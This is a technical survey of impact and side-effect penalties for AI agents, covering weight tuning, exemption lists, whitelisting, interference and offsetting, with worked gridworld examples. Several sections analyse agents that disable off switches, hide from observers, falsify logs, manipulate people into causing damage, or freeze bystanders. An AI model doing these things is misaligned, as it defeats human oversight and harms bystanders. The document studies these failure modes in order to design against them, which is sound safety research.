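Even when a good value exists, a designer may not find it. Lindner and colleagues describe the common practice of starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent behaves as desired. They warn that this can jump straight from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe. As an illustration, suppose a careful plan earns 6 points with a penalty of 3, and a reckless plan earns 10 points with a penalty of 6. The robot chooses the careful plan only if β is between 1.33 and 2. A designer who starts at 10 and keeps halving β never sees it:

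| β | Doing nothing | Careful plan | Reckless plan | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −24 | −50 | nothing |
| 5 | 0 | −9 | −20 | nothing |
| 2.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −5 | nothing |
| 1.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.5 | reckless |

The eight values that Krakovna and colleagues tried in their gridworlds would also miss it, because they include 1 and 3 but nothing in between. A designer working in a simulator can go back and try 1.5, but one working with a real robot learns that 1.25 was too low by seeing the robot do damage.

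A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty at any finite weight β. For example, a robot that earns a point for every bag of flour, without limit, will break a vase if enough flour is behind it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, therefore want the task reward to have an upper bound that the agent can easily get close to.

Amodei and colleagues mention another option, a limited "budget" of impact. A budget of 3 would allow the robot to move the jars, but also to break three vases, because the budget limits the total penalty and the penalty treats a moved jar like a broken vase.

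### Who decides what is exempt

Armstrong and Levinstein treat making a low-impact agent useful as a separate problem. They observe that people often have a much clearer idea of the impact they want than of all the impacts they fear, and propose "targeted loopholes" that let the wanted impact through. For an influence penalty, the simplest loophole is to exempt an object by removing it from J, the set of task-irrelevant entities. With the jars exempt, the jar plan has a penalty of 0 and the vase plan still has a penalty of 1. Someone or something must still determine that the jars should be exempt and the vase should not.

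The designer can write the list. It is shorter than a list of forbidden acts, and a forgotten entry usually makes the robot slow or idle, which people notice. But on this shelf, forgetting the jars leads to a broken vase. The designer also has to foresee what will stand in the robot's way, which changes whenever someone rearranges the shelf. Users are no better at this. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) remark in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* that users often lack the time, patience or foresight to cover everything, and may wrongly assume that the agent has common sense about cats and vases.

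### Tracing causes of the reward

A designer with a causal graph of the environment could try to replace the list with a rule that exempts every entity whose state affects the reward, but this rule would exempt too much. It would exempt the eggs, as well as the jars, because their positions affect how soon the robot gets the flour. But it would also exempt the vase in the original example of the robot and the box, because the vase affects the reward by standing on the shortest path. A person who might switch the robot off would be exempt too. An agent has the strongest motive to disturb whatever stands between it and its reward, so the rule would exempt the entities in most danger.

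A narrower rule would exempt only entities that appear in the reward function. This would protect the vase, but it would also penalize moving the jars, and it would penalize cracking the eggs if only the omelette appears in the reward function.

A third rule would exempt an object only if the task is impossible without changing it. The designer could check this by forbidding changes to one object at a time and planning again. This rule correctly exempts the eggs but not the vase on the robot's path. However, it doesn't exempt any of the jars either, because the robot can still get the flour by breaking the vase.

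The closest published proposal follows the arrows of the causal graph in the other direction. Lindner and colleagues suggest using the graph to find the consequences of reaching a goal, so that the agent does not undo them. This requires a causal graph and a task with a distinct goal state, and they leave other tasks as an open problem. It also doesn't determine whether the jars are irrelevant, because the robot moves them before it reaches the goal.

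### Asking a supervisor

The agent could ask the user which features of its environment it may change. Zhang and colleagues have the agent sort these features into free to change, locked and unknown, and treat the unknown ones as locked until the user says otherwise. This is a strict constraint rather than a penalty, so there is no weight to tune.

To avoid asking the user too many questions, the agent asks only about features that could affect its plans. In one example, a robot has to cross a room and turn off a switch. It first plans as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, so the robot adds the carpet to its list of features to ask about. It then plans again as if the carpet were off limits, and the best route moves a box and opens a door, so it adds those too. The robot repeats this until it finds no new features to add. The final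 list contains the carpet, one door and two boxes, so the robot never has to ask about a third box or an outside door.

If the robot may ask only one question, about a fixed number of features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. A question's regret is the reward the robot loses by asking it instead of the best alternative, and the maximum is taken over every combination of features the user might allow the robot to change. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets placed at random. Their algorithm matched an exhaustive search with less computation. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

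On the shelf, permission to move one jar is useless without permission to move the other two, so a robot that can ask about only one object would have to ask about the vase. If it could ask about three, it could ask about the jars instead. A single question may not be enough if no acceptable plan is known at the start. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh) later extended the approach to this case with an algorithm that asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

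The method requires a complete model of the environment and a user who knows the answers. It works well with an influence penalty, since the user's answers could determine which entities belong to J. But a simple "yes" permits any change to the object. Zhang and colleagues recognize that a user may want to let the robot move a box only a short distance, or open a door only if it closes the door again. Such conditions increase the number of policies the algorithm must compute, in the worst case to the number of states in the environment.

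### Permitting changes instead of objects

Whitelisting avoids some of this by listing the kinds of change that are acceptable. Alexander Turner proposed it in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018). The agent keeps a probability for what each object is, for example 98% that it is a vase. When an action shifts probability from one category to another, such as from vase to shards, the agent is penalized in proportion to the shift, unless that kind of change is on the list. The agent learns the list from examples of acceptable behaviour.

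Whitelisting handles both the eggs and the shelf. The designer shows the agent somebody cracking eggs, which adds that change to the list of permitted changes. A jar moved to a table is still a jar, so moving it has no penalty, while breaking the vase does. Each change on the list has a direction, so the list can permit mending a vase without permitting breaking one. In 100 random gridworlds with moderate noise in the agent's perception, the agent with a whitelist finished every level without a side effect, while an ordinary Q-learning agent broke more than 80 vases.

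TurnTrout argues that an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour. This is true if the agent responds to a missing entry by doing nothing. But suppose the robot has to unwrap three parcels to reach the flour, and nobody has shown it an example of unwrapping. It then has to choose between a penalty for three harmless changes and a penalty for one broken vase, and the original problem returns.

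The method also needs a reliable way to recognize objects, and its categories must not change. TurnTrout acknowledges that it would miss a robot passing strong magnets over a hard drive, since the drive is still a drive when its data are gone. If the agent starts seeing a tiled floor as a collection of tiles instead of one object, it can pull up the tiles without a penalty. Permission to crack eggs covers every egg in the house, including any that somebody is saving for something else.

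### Reading preferences from the room

Shah and colleagues treat the room as evidence, so they need no examples or answers. If someone has lived among fragile vases and the vases are still intact, that person probably cares about them. For each reward that a previous occupant, Alice, might have been pursuing, their algorithm calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room as the robot finds it. It then picks the reward that makes that state most likely and adds it to the task reward.

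In one of their tests, the robot has to use a battery to keep a toy train running. The train stops if it runs for 10 time steps without a new battery. There were two batteries when Alice began, and there is one when the robot arrives, with the train still running. In the hard version of the test, the task reward mentions only a door the robot should go to. Relative reachability and a penalty on any deviation from the initial state both count using the battery as a side effect, so agents trained with either one let the train stop. When the task reward did mention the train, these agents kept it running only if the penalty weight was small. The agent that inferred Alice's preferences delivered the battery in both versions.

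Similar reasoning might settle whether the agent may move the jars. If someone has been using the flour and the vase is still whole, that person must have been moving the jars, so moving them is probably acceptable.

In another test, however, the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken to her goal. The robot could infer nothing about her preferences from the vase being intact, and broke it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it spared the vase, because it considered starting points from which she could have broken it.

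The method assumes that the robot knows how its environment works and that someone has defined the relevant features by hand. It also needs an estimate of how long Alice had been acting, and its inferences get worse if the estimate is too short. The method can infer tasks as well as limits on what the robot should do. Given a task reward of zero and a basket with some apples in it, the robot inferred that it should harvest more. Shah and colleagues are not sure this is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

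### Exempt objects as casualties and tools

Exempting an object removes the penalty for every change to it, including changes that the task does not need. Suppose one of these methods works, and the robot learns that the jars are exempt and the vase is not. It can lift the jars down one by one or sweep all three onto the floor in a single step. The penalty applies to neither action, so a robot that loses a point for every step will sweep them off. Similarly, if eggs are exempt so that a robot can crack two for an omelette, it can drop the other ten without penalty.

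The robot can also use an exempt object to damage something else. Suppose it rolls a jar along the shelf, and the jar hits the vase at the next time step. The no-op form assigns no penalty at the first step, because the action affects only the jar, which is exempt. It also assigns none at the second step, even though the vase breaks, because the jar now hits the vase whatever the robot does, and so every action has the same effect on the vase as the no-op.

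If the jar had not been exempt, rolling it would have incurred a penalty of 1, the same as breaking the vase by hand. The penalty on moving jars therefore gives some protection against harm the robot does with a jar, and exempting the jar removes that protection. A penalty computed over more than one step would include the effect on the vase.

### What remains for a general penalty

The designer could exempt the jars from the influence penalty and penalize specific harms to them separately. With a penalty of 1 for each broken jar, sweeping them to the floor incurs 3, breaking the vase incurs 1 and moving the jars carefully incurs 0. If β is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the time saved by sweeping, the robot moves the jars carefully.

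This brings back the list of forbidden acts, since the robot might also leave a jar open or put it on a hot stove. But the list now covers only the objects the task touches, and Lindner and colleagues think designers can relatively easily anticipate matters directly related to the task. The agent could also learn the penalties from user feedback, as in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022).

The number of objects left to the general penalty depends on the task. A robot fetching flour may touch five things in a kitchen that contains hundreds. It can leave the rest alone and still do the task almost as well, so the penalty only has to make it do that and doesn't have to rank one disturbance against another. A robot tidying the same kitchen touches nearly everything, so the designer has to specify the acceptable changes for nearly every object, which leaves few for the general penalty to cover.

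In the discussion of *Worrying about the Vase*, one commenter argued that tasks such as making money or winning a war unavoidably have many side effects, so an agent needs a detailed model of what its user values to perform them safely. The commenter added that such an agent could also perform simpler tasks safely, without a separate method for avoiding side effects. Turner replied that people may not know whether the agent's values are right, so an impact penalty is worth having as an extra precaution, like an off switch.

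Another commenter proposed that an extra precaution, to be worthwhile, should at least do no harm when the agent's values are already right. The no-op form can fail this condition. Suppose the robot correctly values the vase at 5 points and does not mind moving the jars. Without a penalty, it moves the jars. With the no-op form, it loses 3β points by moving the jars and 5 + β by breaking the vase, so it breaks the vase whenever β is above 2.5. Exempting the jars would prevent this, but someone would have to work out again for each new job which objects the robot should be free to move.

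## Incentives to block other agents

If a side-effect penalty reduces an agent's reward whenever the world changes, the agent may try to stop people from changing it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and their usual example is an agent that takes food away from a person about to eat it.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* defines interference more generally, as any departure from the agent's baseline policy for a purpose other than carrying out its task. The baseline policy is the agent's default course of action, such as doing nothing.

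### A test with the task removed

To make this definition precise, the paper removes the task. It sets the task reward to zero in every state, which leaves the agent with only the part of its reward that concerns side effects, r_aux. The value of a policy π from the starting state s₀ is then

W_π(s₀) = E[r_aux(s₀) + γ · r_aux(s₁) + γ² · r_aux(s₂) + …].

There is an interference incentive if some policy has a higher value than the baseline policy. Without a task, the agent has no good reason to act, so if acting earns more than following the baseline policy, r_aux must be rewarding interference.

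The paper's own method, which rewards an agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, fails this test in its simplest version. The proof uses a world with only two states. We can think of them as one in which the customer's dish is still there and one in which the customer has eaten it. By default the customer eats, but the agent can hold on to the dish instead. The future task will be to reach one of the two states, with probabilities F(dish) and F(eaten). An agent that holds on to the dish can still do either task, because it can let the customer eat later. Once the customer has eaten, it can do only one. Holding on to the dish therefore has the higher value whenever

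F(dish) > (1 − γ) · F(eaten).

With γ = 0.99, the agent keeps the dish from the customer unless the eaten dish is at least 100 times as likely to be the future task.

The remedy adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only when both agents have reached its goal. In a deterministic environment, if the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the reward is γ raised to the larger of N and N′. The real agent no longer gains anything by keeping the dish, because the reference agent let the customer eat it and can never get it back.

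The general proof follows the same reasoning. The larger of N and N′ is always at least N′, so no policy can earn more than the baseline policy. The paper concludes that its method with a baseline policy creates no interference incentive in any deterministic environment.

Suppose a person who walks into a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the person in those cases, and should not break the vase in the other 90%. The paper therefore recommends comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened on this particular occasion, not with an average over all occasions. A simulator can do this by reusing the same random numbers, but the paper gives no way to do it outside a simulation.

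### Taking the customer's sushi

Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a sushi restaurant gridworld, where a belt carries a dish one square closer to the customer after every action. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, on a scale where 0 means taking the dish and 1 means leaving it. Once the customer has eaten, the agent cannot return to a state with the dish, so these penalties count the meal as a loss. Both measures scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline, where the customer also eats the dish. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so penalties with the starting-state baseline led to worse behavior than no penalty.

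With the unreachability penalty, the agent left the sushi alone even when the baseline was the starting state. It can't get back to that state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and has no effect on its choices. The agent's behavior is therefore not due to unreachability being a better measure.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with their pallet. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) stopped it only when using the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues also expect interference from the method that infers people's preferences from the state of a room, because it too uses the starting state as its baseline.

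The future-task experiments used a harder version of the restaurant, in which taking the dish required a longer route. With the exact version of the method and no baseline policy, the agent took the longer route and interfered in every episode; adding a baseline policy eliminated the interference. When a neural network estimated the future-task rewards, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline policy and 0.05 times with one. An agent with no side-effect reward never interfered, since it had no reason to take the longer route.

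According to the paper, rewarding empowerment would discourage irreversible damage, but it would also encourage interference, because an agent has more possible futures while the dish is within its reach than after the customer has eaten it.

### Keeping the agent switched on

The most serious kind of interference is stopping people from switching the agent off. In the comparison of deviation measures, agents under the inaction baseline disabled an off switch when they were penalized only for losses, but not when they were penalized for all changes. The loss-only penalties also passed the sushi test, so passing it does not show that an agent will let people control it.

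The evidence on the starting-state baseline is mixed. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with this baseline, probably because disabling it was irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that an AUP agent with this baseline disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues had chosen the best of several weights for each penalty, which may explain the difference. They also report that the contrast between penalizing losses and penalizing all changes disappeared in another gridworld, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

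Even a penalty on all changes can be much too small. Turner and colleagues consider an auxiliary goal that gives the agent 1 point for every step it stays on. People will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so doing nothing hardly reduces what it could earn for this goal. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is therefore only 1. If the penalty instead compared disabling the switch with being switched off, it would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their default discount. This is why the simpler version of AUP, which looks only one action ahead, failed the test.

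The no-op form of the influence penalty does not depend on what the agent could do later. If the switch is on the list of task-irrelevant entities, disabling it changes its state at once and incurs the full penalty of 1. But the agent could hide in the factory, where nobody can find the switch. Hiding changes only the agent's own position, so it incurs no penalty.

### Why an influence penalty leaves the sushi alone

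The remaining results about influence penalties in this section follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

An influence penalty does not apply to changes that other people cause. If the agent is too far away to affect the dish, the same thing happens to the dish whichever action the agent takes, so all three forms give a penalty of zero while the customer eats.

Suppose the dish is in reach and one of the agent's five actions would knock it off the belt. The no-op form gives a penalty of 1 for that action and 0 for the others. The action form gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, for that action and 0.32 bits for each of the others. The state form gives 0.72 bits whichever action the agent takes, so within that step it neither encourages nor discourages interference.

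The no-op form also passes the formal test. Its penalty is never negative, and doing nothing always has zero penalty, so with the task removed, no policy can do better than doing nothing, even when the environment involves chance. The same argument applies to AUP with its stepwise baseline.

In the room where a person knocks over the vase 10% of the time, the no-op form penalizes the agent by 0.9 for breaking the vase and by 0.1 for stopping the person. Each penalty equals the fraction of the time that the action changes what happens to the vase. But the penalty doesn't depend on who breaks the vase. If an action shuts the person out and also has a 10% chance of toppling the vase, the penalty is zero because the vase is as likely to fall as before.

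### Stopping the belt

Suppose a robot has to work for 20 time steps beside a belt that carries other people's dishes. One dish passes at each step, and the state records whether the current dish is on its way or held up. The robot has four actions. One shoves the passing dish into the rollers, which permanently jams the belt, and the other three don't affect the dishes.

The penalties are the same as for the vase on the bench. Under the state form, working beside the running belt adds 0.811 bits to the penalty at each step, for a total of 16.2 bits, while jamming the belt at the first step adds 0.811 bits only once. The robot therefore has a reason to stop the belt.

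The passing dishes make this incentive worse than it was for the vase. The robot can end the penalty only by stopping the dishes from coming, because if it knocked one dish off the belt, the next would bring the same penalty. The penalty therefore favours an action that leaves all later customers without food.

The action form has the same fault whenever at least five steps remain, as it did with the vase. Both forms also fail the formal test, because a robot with no task would still gain by stopping the belt.

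Under the no-op form, the robot gets no penalty for working beside the belt and a penalty of 1 for jamming it, so the penalty no longer gives it a reason to jam the belt. But the penalty is the same whether the belt had one more dish to deliver or a thousand, because after the first step the belt stays still even if the robot does nothing. If stopping the belt earns the robot 2 extra points on its task, it will jam the belt whenever β is below 2, however many people are waiting.

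The incentive returns if the robot is clumsy. Suppose each step of work has a 10% chance of knocking the passing dish off the belt. The no-op penalty is then 0.1 per step, or 2 over the whole job, compared with 1 for jamming the belt. The robot therefore does better to jam the belt, even though the customers would then lose all 20 dishes instead of about two. The formal test doesn't detect this incentive because, with the task removed, the robot would stand still, receive no penalty and have no reason to touch the belt.

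### A penalty for being watched

The list of task-irrelevant entities might also include people. Seitzer and colleagues' score is based on the assumption that an agent can affect other entities only occasionally and only when they are nearby. This is reasonable for a robot arm and a cup, but a person watching the robot can respond to anything it does, even from across the room.

The effect appears in the empowerment example, where an observer writes down the robot's actions. At the bench, the four equally likely actions lead to four different notes, so the observer's next state has an entropy of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Knowing the action removes all of this entropy. The state form therefore penalizes the robot by 2 bits per step for the observer, compared with 0.811 bits for the vase. Over 20 steps, being watched adds 40 bits to the penalty.

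Each note has an average probability of ¼, so the action form also gives 2 bits for every action, including staying still. The no-op form gives 0 for staying still and 1 for any other action, because those actions change what the observer writes.

All three forms reward the robot for working where nobody can see it. It might close a door, wait until its supervisor has left, or turn a camera to the wall. It can also gain by hiding particular actions. Suppose the robot is at the middle of the bench and hides its arm, so that an observer can see it move left or right but can't tell staying from pushing, the one action that could topple the vase. The possible notes are now "left", "right" and "no movement", with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½, so the influence falls from 2 bits to 1.5 and the penalty falls with it.

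For a software agent, the observer may be a log file that records each command. With 1,000 equally likely commands, the log adds almost 10 bits of measured influence at every step. A designer can exempt the log, but the agent could then delete or falsify it without a penalty.

To limit side effects, Amodei and colleagues suggest encouraging "goal transparency" by training an agent so that an outside observer can easily infer its goal from its actions. A penalty on influence over the observer would discourage this transparency.

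### Paying to speak, or manipulating for free

Listing people as entities also penalizes useful communication. If the robot warns someone about a falling shelf and the person steps aside, the no-op penalty is 1 because the person would have been in a different position without the warning. The robot is penalized similarly for asking a supervisor which objects it may move, because the supervisor would not otherwise have heard the question. This gives the robot less reason to ask, even though asking is one of the better ways to decide which objects belong on the list.

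Exempting people solves these problems but allows the robot to cause damage through them. If it persuades a visitor to break a vase, the no-op form penalizes neither the persuasion nor the breakage. It also failed to penalize the breakage when the exempt jar rolled into the vase, but a person can do far more damage than a jar.

Keeping people on the list only partly closes the gap. If the visitor breaks ten vases at the robot's request, the robot receives a penalty of 1 for the request, instead of the 10 it would receive for breaking them itself. Giving people a higher weight would correct this but would also raise the penalty for warnings and questions.

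Alexander Turner described a related trade-off while developing his whitelisting proposal. He calls an agent "clingy" if it stops other people, as well as itself, from having certain effects. In one of his examples, an agent pushes a vase to one side, and a person who could not otherwise have broken it decides to break it. Including people's responses to the agent in the penalty gives the agent a reason to take away their freedom to act, but leaving them out lets it avoid the penalty by threatening or persuading people to do the damage.

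Turner worked out a step-by-step comparison with inaction that leaves out people's responses. It removes the clinginess but is useful only if the agent can't manipulate anyone. It also assumes that the agent can identify every other relevant agent and predict what each would do. Turner doubted that anyone could separate manipulation from ordinary influence without making value judgements. The penalty would have to distinguish between a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint and one who breaks it for their own reasons after the agent has done something.

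Victoria Krakovna replied that the incentive to manipulate people could be very bad, but she was less sure that including people's responses in the penalty would lead the agent to block them. Preventing people from acting is a large effect, she argued, so such a penalty might instead encourage the agent to avoid undue influence on them. She saw a different conflict, between preventing manipulation and preventing offsetting, which means that the agent undoes its own work to get back to the baseline. A comparison with complete inaction discourages manipulation but can encourage offsetting, while a step-by-step comparison does the reverse. Turner answered that he did not know how to count blocking people as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset.

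The no-op form partly supports Krakovna's view when its list includes people. It penalizes persuading someone, and also holding them back, since they would otherwise have moved. Because it uses the step-by-step comparison, the penalty doesn't recur, so the agent isn't given a reason to offset. But the maximum penalty for one person in one step is 1, and a polite greeting may reach it as easily as a threat. To treat them differently, the designer has to say which influences on people are acceptable, which is the value judgement Turner hoped to avoid.

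### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent can also block people without acting on them. Suppose a robot stops in an empty doorway, and a person then arrives and can't get through. The no-op form doesn't penalize the robot for stopping, because nobody is affected yet, or for staying while the person waits, because doing nothing would also leave it in the doorway. The state form does penalize it while the person waits. If two of the robot's four actions would clear the doorway, its influence over the person is 1 bit per step, so it has a reason to let the person pass.

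Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that such blocking can arise easily. They used 400 random 5 × 5 layouts of the grid worlds described earlier, in which the user and the bystander pursued goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. They tested four levels of assistant ability, with 100 layouts for each. Besides training the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, they trained it to infer the user's goal and help reach it. The table counts the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment, measured over three steps, than with an assistant that acted at random.

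| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant trained on the user's empowerment | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

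The training never rewarded the assistant for harming the bystander. The layouts and abilities were the same in both columns, so the last row shows how much the objective matters. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant trained on the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so the assistant trained on that estimate gained less from freezing the bystander.

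They also examined layouts with the largest losses at each level of ability. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage out of them and stayed in it. In the third case, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed it by moving the box. In the fourth, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby.

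If the bystander were on its list, the no-op form would reliably penalize only the freezing. Standing on a goal or in a passage before the bystander arrives has no immediate effect on anyone. The boxes would probably be exempt, since moving them is how the assistant helps. Leaving the bystander in the corner would not be penalized because it is the same as doing nothing. The experiment counted it as a loss because it compared the trained assistant with a random one, which sometimes moves the box.

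RR and AUP could also miss these losses. Yang and colleagues point out that RR measures which states remain accessible and AUP measures what the agent itself can achieve, but neither measures how much a bystander's own actions matter. For example, a bystander may still be able to reach the same places, but only when the assistant allows it.

As a first remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 further layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant trained for the user alone had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The sum gave the two people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not determine whom the assistant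 should put first. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

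## Undoing effects and delayed effects

The no-op form restarts its comparison at every step, so it gives the agent no reason for offsetting, which means undoing its earlier effects to return to the baseline. This is an advantage when offsetting would defeat the purpose of the task, but a fault when it would be ordinary tidying up.

### Putting the rescued vase back

To test for the bad kind of undoing, Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for moving. It should take the vase off and then stay put for the rest of the 20 steps.

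With the inaction baseline and a discount of 0.99, relative reachability (RR) agents took the vase off the belt, collected the 50 points and put the vase back. They scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. In the baseline the vase ends up broken. An agent that has saved the vase is several steps away from any state where it is broken, so those states are slightly harder to reach than in the baseline, and the agent receives a small penalty at every remaining step. Breaking the vase ends this penalty. Lowering β would not remove the incentive to break it, because once the agent has collected its reward, only the penalty differs between actions.

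RR agents without discounting left the vase off the belt. They could still put it back at any time, so removing it had made no state unreachable and incurred no penalty that putting it back could reduce. But they did put it back when the penalty covered gains in reachability as well as losses. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, every measure in the experiment passed the test, because the agent receives any penalty for the rescue once, at the step that earns the reward, and cannot reverse that penalty by putting the vase back later.

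### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a case in which the agent should undo its own action. The agent must open the front door of a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. It can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

Suppose the agent opens the door at step 1, walks out at step 2 and can close the door at step 3. If the door stays open, the wind breaks the vase at step 5. The penalties here, like the other influence penalties in this section, follow from the definitions. If the door is on the list of task-irrelevant entities, opening it adds a penalty of 1 under the no-op form, because it would otherwise have stayed shut. Closing it adds another 1. The vase breaking adds no penalty, because by then it would break even if the agent did nothing. An agent that closes the door therefore gets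 a total penalty of 2, while one that leaves it open gets 1.

If the agent waits until step 5, it receives a penalty of 2 for closing the door. The no-op would now lead to a broken vase, so saving the vase counts as changing it.

The other two forms also discourage the repair. If one of four equally likely actions moves the door, using an extra step to close it adds 0.811 bits under the state form and 2 bits under the action form.

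The task requires an open door, so a designer would exempt the door from the penalty. The agent would then incur no penalty for opening the door, for closing it at step 3, or for the broken vase. But closing the door takes time, so an agent that loses even a fraction of a point per step will leave it open.

### Adding up changes without keeping a record

A penalty on each step's change counts both making a change and undoing it, so the total shows how much the agent has altered things along the way, even if it has since restored them. A penalty based on inaction since the start instead measures, at every step, how far things are from where they would be if the agent had never acted.

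The table compares the two for the door and for the vase on the belt. It uses total variation distance and counts both objects, although a designer would normally exempt them. The vase would fall off the end of the belt at step 5 if the agent left it there. The agent takes the vase off the belt at step 1. If the agent puts it back at step 2, the vase breaks at step 7.

| Total penalty over 20 steps | Door left open | Door closed again | Vase kept off the belt | Vase put back |
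|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with one step of inaction | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Compared with inaction since the start | 36 | 2 | 20 | 6 |

With the one-step comparison, the agent has no reason to put the vase back, but also none to close the door. The comparison with inaction since the start strongly favours closing the door, because an open door adds 1 to the penalty at each of the 20 steps and the broken vase adds 1 at each of the last 16. It favours putting the rescued vase back for the same reason.

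Canceling the penalty for a change whenever the agent reverses it would not separate the two cases. The agent would have a reason to close the door, but it could also remove a penalty by sending the vase back to be destroyed.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* favors comparing with inaction from the start, and relies on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The designer rewards the agent at every step on which the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt. The paper argues that this is a fair demand, because a designer can say what the task is meant to achieve even without being able to list what the agent should leave alone.

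In the belt example, let R be this reward per step. Keeping the vase safe earns 20R − 20β, putting it back earns 6R − 6β, and never touching it earns 4R, because the vase survives the first four steps anyway. The agent saves the vase and leaves it safe if R exceeds 1.25β.

Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. First, a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore side effects. In the example, if the agent can save the vase only by destroying some other object at step 1, it will still do so once R is above 2.5β. Second, some tasks have no distinct completed state for a designer to reward. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

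### Means and consequences

According to both papers, the agent should be free to undo what it did as a means to its task, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of completing the task, such as the vase being whole. Lindner and colleagues observe that people often want a task done for these consequences, yet a designer can rarely attach a reward to every one of them.

An influence penalty already makes part of this distinction through its list of exempt objects. If the designer exempts the door and the vase on the belt, and uses inaction since the start as the baseline, leaving the door open incurs a penalty of 16 for the vase in the house, and closing it incurs none. Putting the other vase back on its belt no longer reduces the penalty, so the agent now has the right incentive in both cases.

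This works only while the consequences affect only exempt objects. Suppose the vase on the belt holds flowers, which the designer forgot to exempt. If the agent had done nothing, the flowers would be lying on the floor. After the rescue they stand in water, which differs from the baseline at every step, so the agent has a reason to throw them on the floor.

Lindner and colleagues would use a causal graph to define a rule against undoing a goal's consequences. The rule would protect the flowers, because they are downstream of the saved vase. But reaching a goal can also have harmful effects. If an agent's task is to light a fire, the smoke in the room is a consequence of the fire, and the rule would stop the agent from opening a window to let it out.

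### Looking further ahead

With a one-step comparison, the agent that opened the door received no penalty for the vase because the damage came later. Similarly, if an agent drops a vase from a tower and the state records the vase's position, the no-op form penalizes the agent for dropping the vase but not for damaging the car it lands on.

Krakovna and colleagues deal with delayed effects by means of inaction rollouts. A rollout uses a model of the environment to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from some point on. The penalty compares a rollout that begins after the agent's action with one that begins after a no-op. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later time, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all later times. For each source of value x, such as the reachability of one state, they calculate a rollout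 value,

RVₓ(sₜ) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ Vₓ(sₜ₊ₖ), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …,

where sₜ₊ₖ is the state after k further steps of inaction. A permanent loss that begins k steps from now counts for γᵏ of an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 5 steps reduces the penalty by 5%, while a delay of 500 steps leaves less than 1% of it.

With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for breaking the vase when it opens the door. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* points out that the agent then has no reason to close the door, because closing it does not remove the penalty. If closing the door takes longer, the agent leaves it open, walks to the store and lets the vase break.

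The no-op form does worse with rollouts than RR would. Suppose its penalty for each object is the largest difference at any later step. Opening the door then adds 1 for the door and 1 for the vase. Closing it also adds 1 for the door and 1 for the vase, because the vase would otherwise have broken. The careful agent's total penalty is 4, compared with 2 for the careless one. Penalizing only losses of value would remove the penalty for saving the vase, but someone would have to specify the values.

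Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent does nothing after its action. In such a rollout, an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing, so a safe jump looks like a fall. They suggest assuming instead that the agent follows its current policy. An agent whose policy is to close the door would then receive no penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, though, the penalty for opening it has already been assessed, and an agent that reconsiders its plan still gains by leaving without closing the door.

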